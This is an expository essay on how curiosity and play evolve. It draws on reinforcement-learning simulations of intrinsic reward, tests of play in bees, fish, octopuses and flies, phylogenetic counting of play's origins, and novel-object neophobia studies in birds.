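The best reward function rewarded the agent for eating and also encouraged it to open boxes. In lives of 10,000 steps with food available throughout, an agent that had just eaten received 0.7 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. A hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, and slightly less than zero otherwise. Agents with this reward function ate more than agents with the best reward function based on food alone. They ran back and forth between the boxes, while the others mostly stayed near one box, waiting for it to close.

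In a second version, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. This is very hard for an agent that learns only from food, because its discount factor of 0.99 made a meal 1,000 steps away count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a meal now. The best reward function again gave a hungry agent more reward when it opened a box than when it didn't. Agents played with the empty boxes and learned the way to them, so they were ready when the food appeared.

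Some reward functions made agents so interested in the boxes that they kept both open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat enough. The experiment is also limited as evidence about curiosity, because the candidate rewards referred only to hunger and boxes. The search could find a desire to open boxes, which happens to teach the agent useful things, but not a general desire for information.

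### The forgetful bird

The second experiment comes closer to such a desire. A simulated bird lived on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. The bird could see the worm only from the same square. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors.

The bird built a model of its world from experience and planned with it, but the model left out which corridors it had recently checked. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts:

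reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards actions that it has neglected. The search varied a and b, and each life lasted 10,000 steps.

| Reward function | a (eating) | b (neglected actions) | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
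| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that wanted only food typically ate one worm and then got stuck. Its model kept predicting food where it had found some before, so it had no reason to look elsewhere. Moving at random worked much better, and seeking out neglected actions worked better still. The bird with the best reward function had the same faulty model, but its interest in neglected actions outweighed the false predictions. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) argues more generally that curiosity helps organisms find solutions when rewards are rare or deceptive.

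The weights bear on the strong claim because they imply that the bird, by its own reward function, valued novelty above food. An action it had neglected for ten steps earned it about 0.89, six times as much as a meal. The search had selected reward functions only for the number of worms eaten, so this is some evidence that selection for an ordinary necessity can produce a mind that values something else more. But the bird rarely had to choose between novelty and food, since eating took only one step. It was also rewarded for neglected actions whether or not they taught it anything, so this reward was at best a rough stand-in for wanting information.

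### Why the best reward was not fitness itself

Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' limitations. In the world of boxes, life was generally too short for an agent to learn the best policy. With unlimited time, an unchanging world and a suitable learning method, a simple reward for food would have been enough. The bird was limited by its memory. By a count of the moves on its grid, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could eat about once every nine steps, or more than 1,000 times in its life. The best reward made up for only part of what the bird lost by forgetting.

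The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a related conclusion about human preferences. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by aiming directly to have as many descendants as possible, but one without that understanding can do better if it also values intermediate goals, such as eating and sex. Curiosity could be another such goal.

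A temporary push towards exploration can't always replace a lasting motive. Engineers sometimes add "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which policy is best in the end, and their effect fades as the agent learns. In the version where food arrived late, the effect of these rewards would have had to last until the boxes filled. They could not have helped the bird at all, because the policy that left it stuck was the best one according to its own faulty model. A lasting motive is therefore most useful to an agent when experience doesn't correct its mistakes.

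When time is limited, curiosity can be useful even to an agent that would eventually learn the same things without it. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) compared simulated robots, some with no curiosity, some curious about sight, touch and the position of their own bodies, and some also curious about a voice that gave them feedback. The more curious robots performed better. Those without curiosity could eventually handle unfamiliar goals about as well as the most curious ones, but they took much longer to learn how. Such a delay could be fatal to an animal, even if an engineer could make up for it by running the program for longer.

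These experiments show that selection can favour an inner reward for exploring when learners are limited in particular ways. Such limits are common, since all real animals have limited time and memory. But the result may depend on the worlds, learning methods and candidate rewards that the researchers chose. If exploring had usually been dangerous, the same search might well have found a reward for staying put.

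### Childhood as time to explore

The argument is strongest for the young, who have the longest time to use what they learn. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards human childhood as a protected period of exploration. Adults remove two of the main risks of exploring, hunger and injury, by feeding children and keeping danger away.

Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan have modelled young animals that sample their surroundings before they specialise. To see why this order makes sense, suppose a young animal lives in a place that is equally likely to be wet or dry, and can grow a body suited to either. Each season it can either grow or look for a clue, which is right 80% of the time. A season of growth counts for 1 if it suits the place and 0 if it doesn't.

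With ten seasons to develop, the animal would average 5 by guessing and 7.2 by taking one clue and growing to match it. Waiting for a second clue would lower the average to 6.9. With twenty seasons, one clue gives an average of 15.2, but the best plan is to take a second, which raises it to about 16.1. The animal should then start growing if the two clues agree and keep looking if they conflict. Two animals with the same inherited rule can therefore stop exploring at different ages if one happens to receive clearer clues.

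A longer period of development makes more exploration worthwhile here, but this does not show that childhood became long *because* exploration was useful. Large bodies and brains take time to grow anyway, and selection might have favoured using that time to learn. The example also doesn't show that exploring requires a motive, since an animal could follow the rule without any desire to know. But when the boxes stayed empty for 10,000 steps, the agents could not learn anything from meals, so an inner reward had to make exploring worthwhile.

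### Curiosity as a learned taste

Even if exploration is useful, selection may not have built a special motive for it. Animals might start with hunger, thirst and fear, and come to like exploring because it often leads to food or safety. Clark Hull's drive theory, once among the most influential theories of motivation in psychology, explained behaviour in this way. In Hull's theory, something that repeatedly precedes the satisfaction of a basic need becomes rewarding in its own right, as the sound of a tin opener might for a cat.

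Singh and colleagues review two main reasons why most psychologists rejected this explanation for curiosity. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to anything else. Second, learned rewards usually lose their power unless the original reward keeps following them, but the opportunity to explore remains attractive without it. The first reason seems stronger to me, because animals can keep up a habit for a long time when it is rewarded only occasionally.

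Ordinary reward learning can still account for some exploration. In the world of boxes, the best food-only reward function also subtracted a tiny amount for every step the agent spent hungry. Estimates for untried actions started close to zero, so the actions the agent had tried soon looked worse than the rest. It therefore explored efficiently without being rewarded for it. This effect wears off as the estimates settle, so it explains interest in new surroundings better than a lifelong habit of investigating.

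The Transmitter's *Wouldn't you like to know?* (2026) reports new findings suggesting that mice seek information for its own sake and that their brains represent the desire for knowledge separately from the desire for a reward. This counts against the idea that mice want information only as a means to the reward. It doesn't establish whether the desire evolved or was learned, because a brain could also come to represent a learned desire separately.

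### Curiosity and complex brains

Curiosity might instead come with a large brain, whatever the reason selection favoured the brain. The simulations suggest that an exploratory motive doesn't need a large brain. The agent in the world of boxes learned with little more than a table of numbers, and it benefited from an inner reward partly because it was a limited learner. A better brain might need that help less, but it could also do more with what it discovered, so we can't tell from theory alone whether curiosity should rise or fall with brain size.

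Curiosity may also influence evolution. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, argue that infants select their own learning experiences through their actions, and that this has deep implications for evolution as well as development. Poli and colleagues (2026) try to show how curiosity could shape a brain, and Bownds (2026) reproduces the abstract of their study in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*.

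Poli and colleagues studied how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored, then built the mechanisms they identified into recurrent neural networks, whose feedback connections let them retain information over time. The networks chose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise, under physical constraints like those on a brain. After training, they reproduced features of human synaptic development and of the adult brain's architecture, and they could combine familiar parts in new ways, an ability called compositional generalisation. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity, long seen as a consequence of complex brains, also drives their complexity.

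DoNews' *研究发现好奇心驱动类脑结构演化*, an automatically generated news brief, adds that the networks switched tasks when their rate of learning reached a set threshold. It also reports that highly curious networks developed until they resembled the brain of a person about 20 years old, while less curious ones stopped at about age nine. If that is accurate, this difference is better evidence that curiosity had an effect than the resemblance to brains alone.

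Even so, a network that resembles a brain need not have developed as brains do. Bownds, who admits to lacking the expertise to evaluate the details, notes that reproducing selected summary properties of infants' brains does not show that those brains develop by the same algorithm. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, trained recurrent networks on a single working-memory task. Only the networks with both brain-like spatial layouts and limits on where information entered and left could predict real brain activity that had not been used in their training. These networks did not choose what to learn, so the result shows that some resemblance to a brain can arise without curiosity. It doesn't contradict the result from Poli and colleagues, who studied different features of the brain.

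Poli and colleagues built curiosity into their networks from the start, so their results cannot explain how it evolved in animals. A change in how one network develops also does not show that curious animals left more offspring, or that their descendants inherited more complex brains.

Comparisons between species could help distinguish between these explanations. If curiosity is only a by-product of brain size, species with brains of similar size should be about equally curious, however they live. If selection acts on curiosity itself, their curiosity should vary with how often investigating benefits them and how often it gets them killed.

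## How to recognise play and count the lineages that show it

To compare curiosity across species, we need a behaviour we can recognise in all of them, and play is an obvious candidate. A kitten batting a cork across the floor gets no food from it and seems to be finding out what the cork will do. If animals as distant from cats as octopuses and bees also play, then clever animals in general may investigate things for no particular reason.

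But people recognise play in a kitten partly because it resembles the play of children, which is not much help with a fish. Some early nineteenth-century authorities reported play in crabs, ants and fish on the strength of anecdotes. By the 1920s scientists mostly confined it to humans and other "intelligent" mammals. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, blames the lack of clear criteria for telling play from other behaviour, and sets out five. A behaviour must meet all of them in at least one respect:

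1. It is not fully functional where it occurs, because some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
2. The animal does it spontaneously, voluntarily or because doing it is rewarding.
3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour in form or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or awkward, or appear unusually early in life.
4. The animal repeats it during at least part of its life, but not in a rigidly fixed form.
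5. It starts when the animal is well fed, healthy, free from severe stress and not busy with something urgent.

The fourth criterion excludes one-off accidents and the unvarying pacing of some caged animals. None of the five criteria refers to fun, which is hard to establish in animals such as turtles. Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, find two of the criteria awkward to apply, because adults of some species get immediate benefits from playing, which arguably makes their play functional, and because mild stress can make animals play more.

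### A clear case: bumblebees

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) tested bumblebees against the criteria for play. During an earlier experiment, they had noticed bees rolling small balls on their way to and from food, for no apparent benefit. They then connected a nest to an arena where a clear path led to unlimited sugar water and pollen. Nine wooden balls on one side of the path could roll, and nine on the other side were fixed to the floor. Over 18 days, with three hours of access a day, 45 bees rolled balls a total of 910 times, with one bee responsible for 117 of those.

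The bees did not seem to be looking for food. They never extended their tongues towards a ball, and most kept rolling balls on later days, after they had found the feeders. They were not clearing a path either, since they pushed balls in all directions, including onto the path. The males rolled balls 330 times without any sign of trying to mate with them, and all 16 of their mating attempts were with females.

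Two comparisons suggest that the bees found rolling rewarding. Before their first roll, they entered the areas with loose and fixed balls about equally often. Afterwards, they visited the loose balls 1,467 times and the fixed ones 952 times. In a separate experiment, 42 bees walked alternately through a blue chamber and a yellow chamber, and only one colour ever had balls in it. When the bees later chose between the two chambers, both empty, their choices shifted towards the colour where they had found balls. This result alone could mean that bees prefer a chamber containing objects to an empty one, but the preference for loose balls over fixed ones suggests that the movement mattered.

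The other criteria are easier to check. Rolling is not part of how bees handle flowers, and single rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds. The bees had plenty of food, and the researchers hardly handled them. Young bees also rolled more than old ones, which fits the pattern of play in mammals. When they first met the balls, bees up to three days old averaged 11 rolls each, and those over ten days old averaged 4.

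### A doubtful case: fish and laser pointers

Eisenbeiser, Serbe-Kamp and colleagues (2022), in *Gills Just Want to Have Fun*, shone red, green and blue laser pointers into aquariums at three pet shops. Of 66 species, 58 responded to the moving spot, but even a brief turn towards the light counted as a response. Fish from only 15 species chased or tracked the spot for five seconds or more.

The behaviour arguably meets the first criterion, because a spot of light is neither food nor a rival, though a fish may not know that. Eisenbeiser and colleagues cite an earlier study whose researchers thought reef fish were defending their territory when they lunged at a red spot circling their anemone. The behaviour may not meet the second criterion either, because the fish could not turn the light on or off. Some species followed the spot, while another fled from it. Tiger barbs in the laboratory began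 to lose interest after about two weeks of several sessions a day, as they might with any harmless novelty.

Eisenbeiser and colleagues conclude that the fish may have been playing or investigating something new, and they propose giving fish a button that switches on the laser. If a fish kept pressing it, that would be much better evidence of play. Cats chase laser spots in much the same way, and most people call that play without this kind of test.

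### The record by lineage

| Lineage | Reported examples | Kind of play | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Dogs, monkeys, otters, rats, kangaroos; apparently the platypus | Object, locomotor and social | Very strong, with hundreds of experiments on rats alone |
| Birds | Keas, ravens, junglefowl chicks | Object, locomotor and social | Strong |
| Crocodilians | A saltwater crocodile attacking a ball on a rope | Object | Weak, because it could be hunting |
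| Turtles | An adult that banged a basketball around its tank for years; young turtles with one another | Object and social | Suggestive, from few animals |
| Lizards | A Komodo dragon shaking shoes and boxes | Object | Suggestive, from few animals |
| Frogs | Wrestling in poison frogs | Social | Weak, because it could be fighting |
| Fish | Elephantfish pushing balls, stingrays competing for one | Object, perhaps social | Mixed |
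| Octopuses | Jetting bottles, handling Lego | Object | Fairly good |
| Insects | Bees with balls, wasps sparring, flies on a turntable | Object, social and locomotor | Good for bees, less certain for the others |
| Spiders | A little research | Unclear | Too thin to count |

Burghardt describes how the Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington pulled notebooks from a keeper's pocket, played tug-of-war with her favourite keeper, and shook objects as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them. This is much stronger evidence of play than the crocodile's attacks on its ball, because a predator trying to feed would eventually have tried to swallow something.

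Toomey's *“She’s Bouncing the Ball!” On the Uncanny Way Octopuses Play* describes an experiment in which Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave eight giant Pacific octopuses at the Seattle Aquarium a floating pill bottle in ten 30-minute trials. All eight touched or mouthed the bottles. Two also squirted water at them repeatedly, and one of these kept sending its bottle to the far end of the tank, where the current brought it back each time. Mather compares this to bouncing a ball. But octopuses also squirt water at things they want to be rid of, so this one may have been trying to drive the bottle away each time it returned. Switching off the current would help distinguish the two explanations, because an octopus that wanted the bottle back would then have to fetch it.

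*When do octopuses play?* (2006) reports a test that avoids this problem. On seven consecutive days, fourteen common octopuses received two Lego objects and two kinds of food. Nine did something playful with the Lego, mostly between the third and sixth days, after exploring it. Jarmoluk and Pelled described play in another species in *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses* (2025).

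*Flies can choose to play, reveals new study* (Northumbria University, 2025) describes an unusual kind of locomotor play, in which the animal lets itself be moved. Researchers put 95 fruit flies, one at a time, under a low glass dome with food, water and a spinning disc, and filmed each for 3 to 14 days. Another 95 had a disc that stayed still. Many flies avoided the spinning disc, but others kept returning to it and stayed for long periods. When two discs took turns to spin, flies followed the motion from one to the other. Leipzig University (2025) adds that the team could distinguish flies that walked onto the disc from those that landed on it after a clumsy jump, and that unplanned visits were rare among the regular riders. The movement itself evidently attracted some flies, but it is harder to say which serious behaviour riding a disc is a playful version of.

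Flies also showed what Pattison, in *Fly ball!*, describes as "play-like" learning. Scientists at Harvard recorded nearly 30,000 contacts between 48 male flies and small plastic balls. The flies grabbed the balls, threw them and walked on top of them. But flies do not normally seek out such objects, so the scientists steered them to the balls with a rotating pattern of stripes, which flies follow reflexively. The behaviour therefore may not meet the requirement that play be voluntary.

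Burghardt cites a study of another insect, the paper wasp, in which females had brief play fights in the months before they competed in earnest. Eisenbeiser and colleagues mention research on spiders only in passing.

### Counting origins on a tree

Burghardt concludes that play has arisen many times. To count how many, biologists would mark each branch of the evolutionary tree as playing or not playing, then look for the history that needs the fewest changes between the two.

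Among mammals, lizards, turtles, crocodilians and birds, mammals split off first, then lizards, then turtles, and crocodilians are the closest living relatives of birds. If only mammals and birds played, and the more distant relatives of all five groups did not, the simplest history would be that play arose twice. A single origin in the common ancestor of all five groups would require four changes instead of two, because lizards, turtles and crocodilians would each have had to lose play.

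Now suppose we accept that the Komodo dragon, the turtle with the basketball and the crocodile were playing. Then all five groups play, and a single origin can explain this. Finding more animals that play has reduced the number of independent origins from two to one. The count therefore depends as much on reliable evidence that some groups do not play as on evidence that others do.

The answer also depends on how much harder play is to gain than to lose. If each loss counts as 1 and each gain as *g*, two separate origins in mammals and birds total 2*g*, while one origin followed by three losses totals *g* + 3. The explanation with the lower total is better, so a single origin is the better explanation whenever *g* is more than 3. Nobody knows the right value of *g*, but it is usually easier to imagine a species losing a behaviour than gaining it.

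Such a tree can also mislead if its branches are too broad. Burghardt's tree marks a whole group as playing if there is convincing evidence from at least one species, although most species in these groups have no record of play. It therefore marks all lizards as playing on the evidence from one species, the Komodo dragon. Play may have evolved several times among lizards alone if only a few distantly related kinds of lizard play.

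For these reasons, published suggestions about how many times play evolved differ considerably. *The Evolution of Playfulness, Play and Play-Like Phenomena* treats play as at least as old as the first mammals and says it may have evolved independently in birds, fish, turtles and octopuses, which would make five origins, not counting insects. Eisenbeiser and colleagues suggest that play may be older than the split between the ancestors of ray-finned fish and those of land vertebrates, about 450 million years ago. In that case, play in all these vertebrates could have a single origin.

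Octopuses are more likely to be a separate case. *When do octopuses play?* calls an origin shared with vertebrates "highly unlikely" because their last common ancestor might not have had the mental capacity for play. This argument is weaker now that bees, with very small brains, have met the criteria. A better reason is that clams, snails and many kinds of worm descend from the same ancestor but have no comparable record of play, so if play had a single origin, it would have to have been lost many times. If octopuses and bees both count, a reasonable minimum is three origins, one each for vertebrates, molluscs and insects.

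Even this may lump together different things. Pellis and Pellis argue that object, locomotor and social play can evolve separately. Rodents, for instance, have plenty of social and locomotor play but little or no object play. In species with several kinds, each kind peaks at a different age, and an individual that does more of one does not necessarily do more of the others. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a paper on wild orangutans, describes their separate evolution as still under debate. If the kinds are separate, the sparring wasps and the ball-rolling bees show different traits, and we should count the origins of each kind separately.

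### How the record misleads

Most of the evidence for play outside mammals comes from zoos, laboratories and pet shops. Captivity removes hunger and predators and provides objects to handle, such as Lego bricks, so it may bring out behaviour that the animals would rarely show in the wild. If bees never roll anything outside a laboratory, natural selection can't have favoured ball-rolling itself, though it may have favoured a more general liking for handling objects. The evidence for birds is better in this respect. For example, *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications* (Bapat, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reports on ravens that could fly freely.

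Observers also judge animals by their resemblance to us. Pellis and Pellis give the example of young cockroaches, which go through the motions of fighting without the usual results. One authority on play declined to call this play, though nearly everyone would call it play if two puppies did the same. Some researchers even classed the play of young rats as immature aggression until brain studies showed that the two involve different mechanisms.

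Published reports can also make play look more common than it is, because a turtle that plays with a basketball gets into the literature and one that ignores it usually doesn't. If keepers watch 1,000 reptiles, and each has a 1% chance of doing something that looks like play, there will be about ten reports even if no reptile ever plays. Eisenbeiser and colleagues did report a negative result. An earlier study had described three white-spotted cichlids that repeatedly knocked over a self-righting thermometer. Eisenbeiser's team gave thermometers to three fish of the same species and saw no interaction with them in ten weeks.

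Failing to see play is also weak evidence that a species doesn't play. Two of the eight octopuses in Seattle squirted the bottle repeatedly. If a quarter of all giant Pacific octopuses would do this, someone who tested three would have a 42% chance of seeing none of them do it. Before recording that a species does not play, we need to know how many animals researchers watched, for how long, and whether the animals had anything to play with.

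### What separate origins say about other planets

Several independent origins of play would lend some support to Arik Kershenbaum's prediction that curiosity will evolve on other worlds, because repeated evolution suggests that a trait evolves easily. But vertebrates, octopuses and insects all inherited nerve cells and muscles from common ancestors, and all can learn from reward. Burghardt notes that play draws on old brain and neurotransmitter systems that many species share. The lineages may have separately evolved only a new use for what they had inherited.

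The cases are therefore evidence about animals that already have nerves, muscles and a capacity for reward, not about how often life evolves these traits or what minds built in some other way would do. The lineages in the table also belong to just three of the roughly thirty animal phyla, or major body plans. Those three include the animals with the most complex brains, which fits the idea that intelligence and play go together. But three phyla on a single planet are a very small sample, and it is hard to say how many other lineages had a fair opportunity to evolve play and did not.

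### What play might be for

In 1898 Karl Groos argued that young animals play to perfect the instincts they will need as adults, such as fighting, hunting and courting. If so, the movements of play should match the serious ones, and animals that play more should do better later.

Rats do not fit this theory well, at least where fighting is concerned. In a real fight, a rat tries to bite its opponent's lower back, flanks or face. In play, it tries to nuzzle the nape of its partner's neck, and if the partner does not defend itself, the rat nuzzles it briefly and leaps away. In *Play fighting revisited*, Pellis, Pellis and Ham (2024) consider the practice theory of play fighting wrong or at best incomplete. Adult rats touch the nape in courtship, so young rats could be practising for that instead. Pellis and Pellis report that more complex forms of play appear to affect the development of sexual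 performance, but they find little evidence that the simplest forms benefit the animal at all.

Lynda Sharpe tested the theory more directly in wild meerkats and found that play did not make them better at fighting later. Play could still have taught them something else, but a version of the theory that allows for any skill would be very hard to refute.

Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff suggested in 2001 that much physical play is "training for the unexpected". A young animal that tumbles may be learning to cope with falls, collisions and sudden frights, more than perfecting a particular move. The meerkat findings do not contradict this, since an animal could get better at recovering its balance without winning more fights. A proper test would compare how animals that had played a lot and animals that had played little handle an unfamiliar accident.

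Burghardt's surplus resource theory holds that animals play when they have spare energy, safety, time and a varied repertoire of behaviour. This helps explain why reptiles seem to play less than mammals, since most get no parental care and their metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's. Play may begin as a by-product of boredom or spare energy with no lasting effect, and selection may later turn it into exercise or a way to develop skills. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* found that chicks from a line bred for low fear of humans played more than those from a fearful line, which fits the theory. The octopuses with Lego fit it less well, since the hungrier ones played about as much as the others, although a difference would be hard to detect among fourteen animals.

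The best-known field evidence that play is beneficial comes from Robert and Johanna Fagen's work on brown bears, in which cubs that played more were more likely to survive. Play may have helped them survive, but the surplus resource theory predicts the same pattern, because a well-fed cub has more energy to play and is also less likely to die. The association is evidence of a benefit only to the extent that the cubs were equally healthy to begin with.

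The benefit of play need not involve learning. Pellis and Pellis describe a mathematical model in which an animal gains by drawing a rival into play, because the rival wastes more of the resources it needs for growth than the initiator does. Suppose a bout uses 1 unit of the initiator's energy and 2 units of its rival's. Both have less energy than before, but the initiator is 1 unit better off relative to its rival.

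### Is play a sign of curiosity?

Play and curiosity both involve acting without a known use for the result. But the five criteria for play don't include gaining information, so an animal could meet all of them without learning anything.

Researchers who study animals often distinguish play from exploration. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes exploration as finding out what an object could be used for, and object play as using it in those ways. This fits the octopuses, which explored the Lego before they played with it. Galpayage Dona and colleagues use a similar distinction to argue that the bees were playing. Exploration should have fallen off soon after the bees first encountered the balls, but rolling increased for a few days before it declined. That increase is their best argument that rolling was play, but it is also a reason to doubt that the bees rolled the balls out of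 curiosity about them.

The distinction is not absolute, because an animal can go on learning what it can do with an object after it has learned what the object is. Mather says that someone bouncing a ball is trying to work out what they can do with it, which is a way of seeking information. The bees, however, chose to roll balls but showed no obvious learning, since they got no faster with experience. The flies at Harvard did learn from handling balls, and came to prefer those that stayed still, but only after the scientists had steered them to the balls.

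An experiment could distinguish enjoyment of rolling from curiosity. Researchers could give bees an ordinary ball and one with an off-centre weight, which wobbles in a way that takes practice to predict. A bee that simply enjoys rolling might prefer either ball, and its preference should not depend on how well it can predict the wobble. A curious bee should favour the weighted ball at first and lose interest as it learns how the ball moves. Researchers could also measure how strong the curiosity is by making the bee leave a feeder that is about to close in order to reach the balls. The bees in the original study had unlimited food, so they gave up very little by stopping to roll a ball.

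## How to compare species in their response to new things

Many animals keep well away from objects they have never seen before. Biologists call avoidance of new things neophobia and attraction to them neophilia. To compare species, they mostly use the novel-object test, which requires only a dish of food, an unfamiliar object and a clock.

The experimenter first gives the animal its usual food and times how long it takes to touch it. In a separate trial, often on another day, the experimenter puts the object beside the dish and times the animal again. The result is a difference score:

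difference score = time to touch the food with the object there − time to touch it without.

*Constitutive gene expression differs in three brain regions important for cognition* reports feeding times for 15 house sparrows. On average they took 94 seconds to feed from the dish alone and 1,031 seconds with a new object there, so the difference score is 1,031 − 94 = 937 seconds, or nearly 16 minutes. The score depends heavily on the object. The same birds took 2,275 seconds to feed when the object was a keychain and only 212 when it was an egg, which would give scores of 2,181 and 118.

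Subtracting the time an animal takes to eat without the object corrects for animals that are slow to eat anyway. A bird that takes 10 seconds without the object and 70 with it gets the same score as one that takes 200 and 260. But the length of the trial limits the score. If trials last 20 minutes, a bird that normally eats after 200 seconds cannot score more than 1,000, however long it would have stayed away.

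### What a quick approach can mean

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a bird is curious. A picture caption in a press release on idw, a German science news service, describes birds as curious because they went quickly to their food despite a novel object. A bird may do that because it is hungry or because the object doesn't frighten it, without being interested in the object. A falcon that ate and left would get the same score as one that ate and then took the object apart.

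A high score is ambiguous too, because a bird that spent ten minutes inspecting the object before it ate would look neophobic. Other delays have nothing to do with the object. In *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors*, grackles often failed to come to the table whether or not there was anything new on it, probably because they weren't hungry enough. *Street smart* points out that avoidance counts as neophobia only if novelty causes it, rather than a more general fear.

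Even real neophobia may be specific to one kind of novelty. House sparrows that were slow to feed beside new objects were not reliably slow to enter new places, according to *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*. A species' score with a plastic object is therefore a poor guide to how readily it would explore unfamiliar woodland.

Neophilia and neophobia can also both be high in the same animal. If one animal has an urge to approach of strength 8 and an urge to avoid of strength 9, and another has urges of 1 and 2, both stay away and the test can't distinguish them. If they lost their fear, the first would approach much more eagerly than the second.

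Young wild orangutans seem to be of the first kind. Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023) hung a log filled with honey in the forest canopy of Sumatra and watched 23 orangutans over 170 trials (*Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity*). Young animals started to approach after 3.4 minutes on average, mothers after 8.6, and adult males without the large cheek pads of dominant males after 19.9. But the young were more likely than those males to scratch themselves or make calls associated with agitation. They may have been more fearful to begin with, or coming closer may have frightened them.

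The same experiment helps to separate interest from hunger. When more of the forest's trees were in fruit, the orangutans looked at the log for longer but were slower to approach it. If looking time and speed of approach both measured curiosity, they should have increased together. The honey was presumably part of the attraction, and it matters less to an animal that has eaten well.

### The largest comparison so far

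In the ManyBirds Project, 129 researchers from 24 countries ran the novel-object test in much the same way. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,439 birds of 136 species from 25 orders, the broad groups into which biologists divide birds. The objects were between a third and a half of the bird's size, with blue, yellow, green and red parts, some of them shiny, and nothing that looked like an eye. The researchers placed the object about 10 centimetres from the dish for small birds and 20 for large ones. Where possible, they repeated the test about two weeks later, often with a different object.

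Grebes and flamingos were the most neophobic, and falcons and pheasants were among the least, according to the University of Exeter's *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behaviour shape neophobia*.

One aim was to test whether such differences last. Repeatability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from steady differences between individuals, so at 0 a bird's first result doesn't help predict its second. Repeatability was 0.52 for the time taken to touch food beside the object, but it was also 0.43 with no object present, so some birds were simply slow to start eating. After allowing for diet, habitat and similar factors, Miller and colleagues put repeatability at 0.61 with the object there, but only 0.27 for difference scores. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another always lowers repeatability somewhat, but the lower figure is probably the fairer estimate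 of how stable the response to novelty itself is.

Species also differed consistently, accounting for about 39% of the variation in difference scores. Families and orders differed consistently too, but less strongly. This is a reason to think that neophobia has evolved and is not only a result of each bird's experience.

Shared ancestry complicates the search for causes. Suppose that six related parrots all eat very few foods and all avoid new objects. They may have inherited both traits from a single ancestor, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The team's statistical model therefore included the birds' family tree. It gave these estimates for difference scores:

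| Comparison | Change in score (seconds) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each further kind of food in the diet | −62 | −109 to −13 |
| Non-migratory instead of migratory | −136 | −275 to −6 |
| Each further type of habitat used | −4 | −42 to 39 |
| Thrives in places altered by people | +97 | −12 to 211 |
| Holds a territory all year instead of none | −81 | −310 to 141 |

Only the intervals for diet and migration exclude zero, and the migration interval barely does. By the diet estimate, a species that eats five kinds of food should hesitate about 250 seconds less than one that eats a single kind, other things being equal. The team also analysed the two waiting times separately. Diet and migration mattered there too, as did several factors that had shown no clear effect on difference scores, including habitat and domestication.

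Diet may be linked to neophobia because birds that avoid unfamiliar things never discover new foods, which keeps the species specialised. It could equally be that specialists have little to gain from new things, so selection has made them warier. The test can't show whether the neophobia or the specialisation came first. Migrants pass through places they don't know well and have little time to learn which unfamiliar things are harmless. A single mistake can kill, so they may do better to keep their distance.

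We should see this sort of pattern if selection adjusts a species' response to novelty to suit its way of life. The team did not examine brain size, so the result doesn't show that brain size is irrelevant. Low neophobia and curiosity are also different traits, so the result is only indirect evidence about how curiosity evolves.

The method has other limits. In the first round, only 65% of the birds touched the food while the object was there, so for the rest we know only that they would wait longer than the trial lasted. Just three species ate six or more kinds of food, and two of those were highly neophobic, against the trend. The researchers could not make every bird equally hungry. They also tested 56% of the birds in company, expecting this to make them bolder, but in most analyses these birds were more hesitant, perhaps because each was waiting for another to go first. Fruit-eating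 birds may also be attracted to bright colours for reasons unrelated to novelty.

The link with diet may not hold outside birds either. Forss (2019) notes in *Differences in novel food response between Pongo* that most great apes have very varied diets but are rather neophobic, especially in the wild.

### Crows and zoo animals

For *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids* (2022), Miller, Lambert and colleagues tested 241 birds from ten species of corvid, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays. On average, the birds took about four times as long to touch their food when a strange object was next to it, according to *Worldwide study finds differences in avian fear of the unknown* (2021). Species that use cities, live in family groups, form large flocks or specialise in storing food were less wary of strange objects. Only flock size affected their wariness of new foods.

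The ManyBirds team left these corvids out of its analysis because their trials had stopped after ten minutes, so the two sets of results are independent, but they do not fully agree. City life was associated with lower neophobia among corvids, while the larger ManyBirds sample did not support the idea that birds adapt to human surroundings because they are less neophobic. The corvids' diets were too similar to reveal any effect of specialising. Ten species are also very few for separating seven possible causes, since a species that lives in cities may also form large flocks there.

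The age of the animals tested could change which of two species appears more neophobic, or fearful of new things. *Development of cognition in corvids* reports that young ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crows, are more neophobic than adults, whereas ravens and carrion crows become more neophobic as they grow up.

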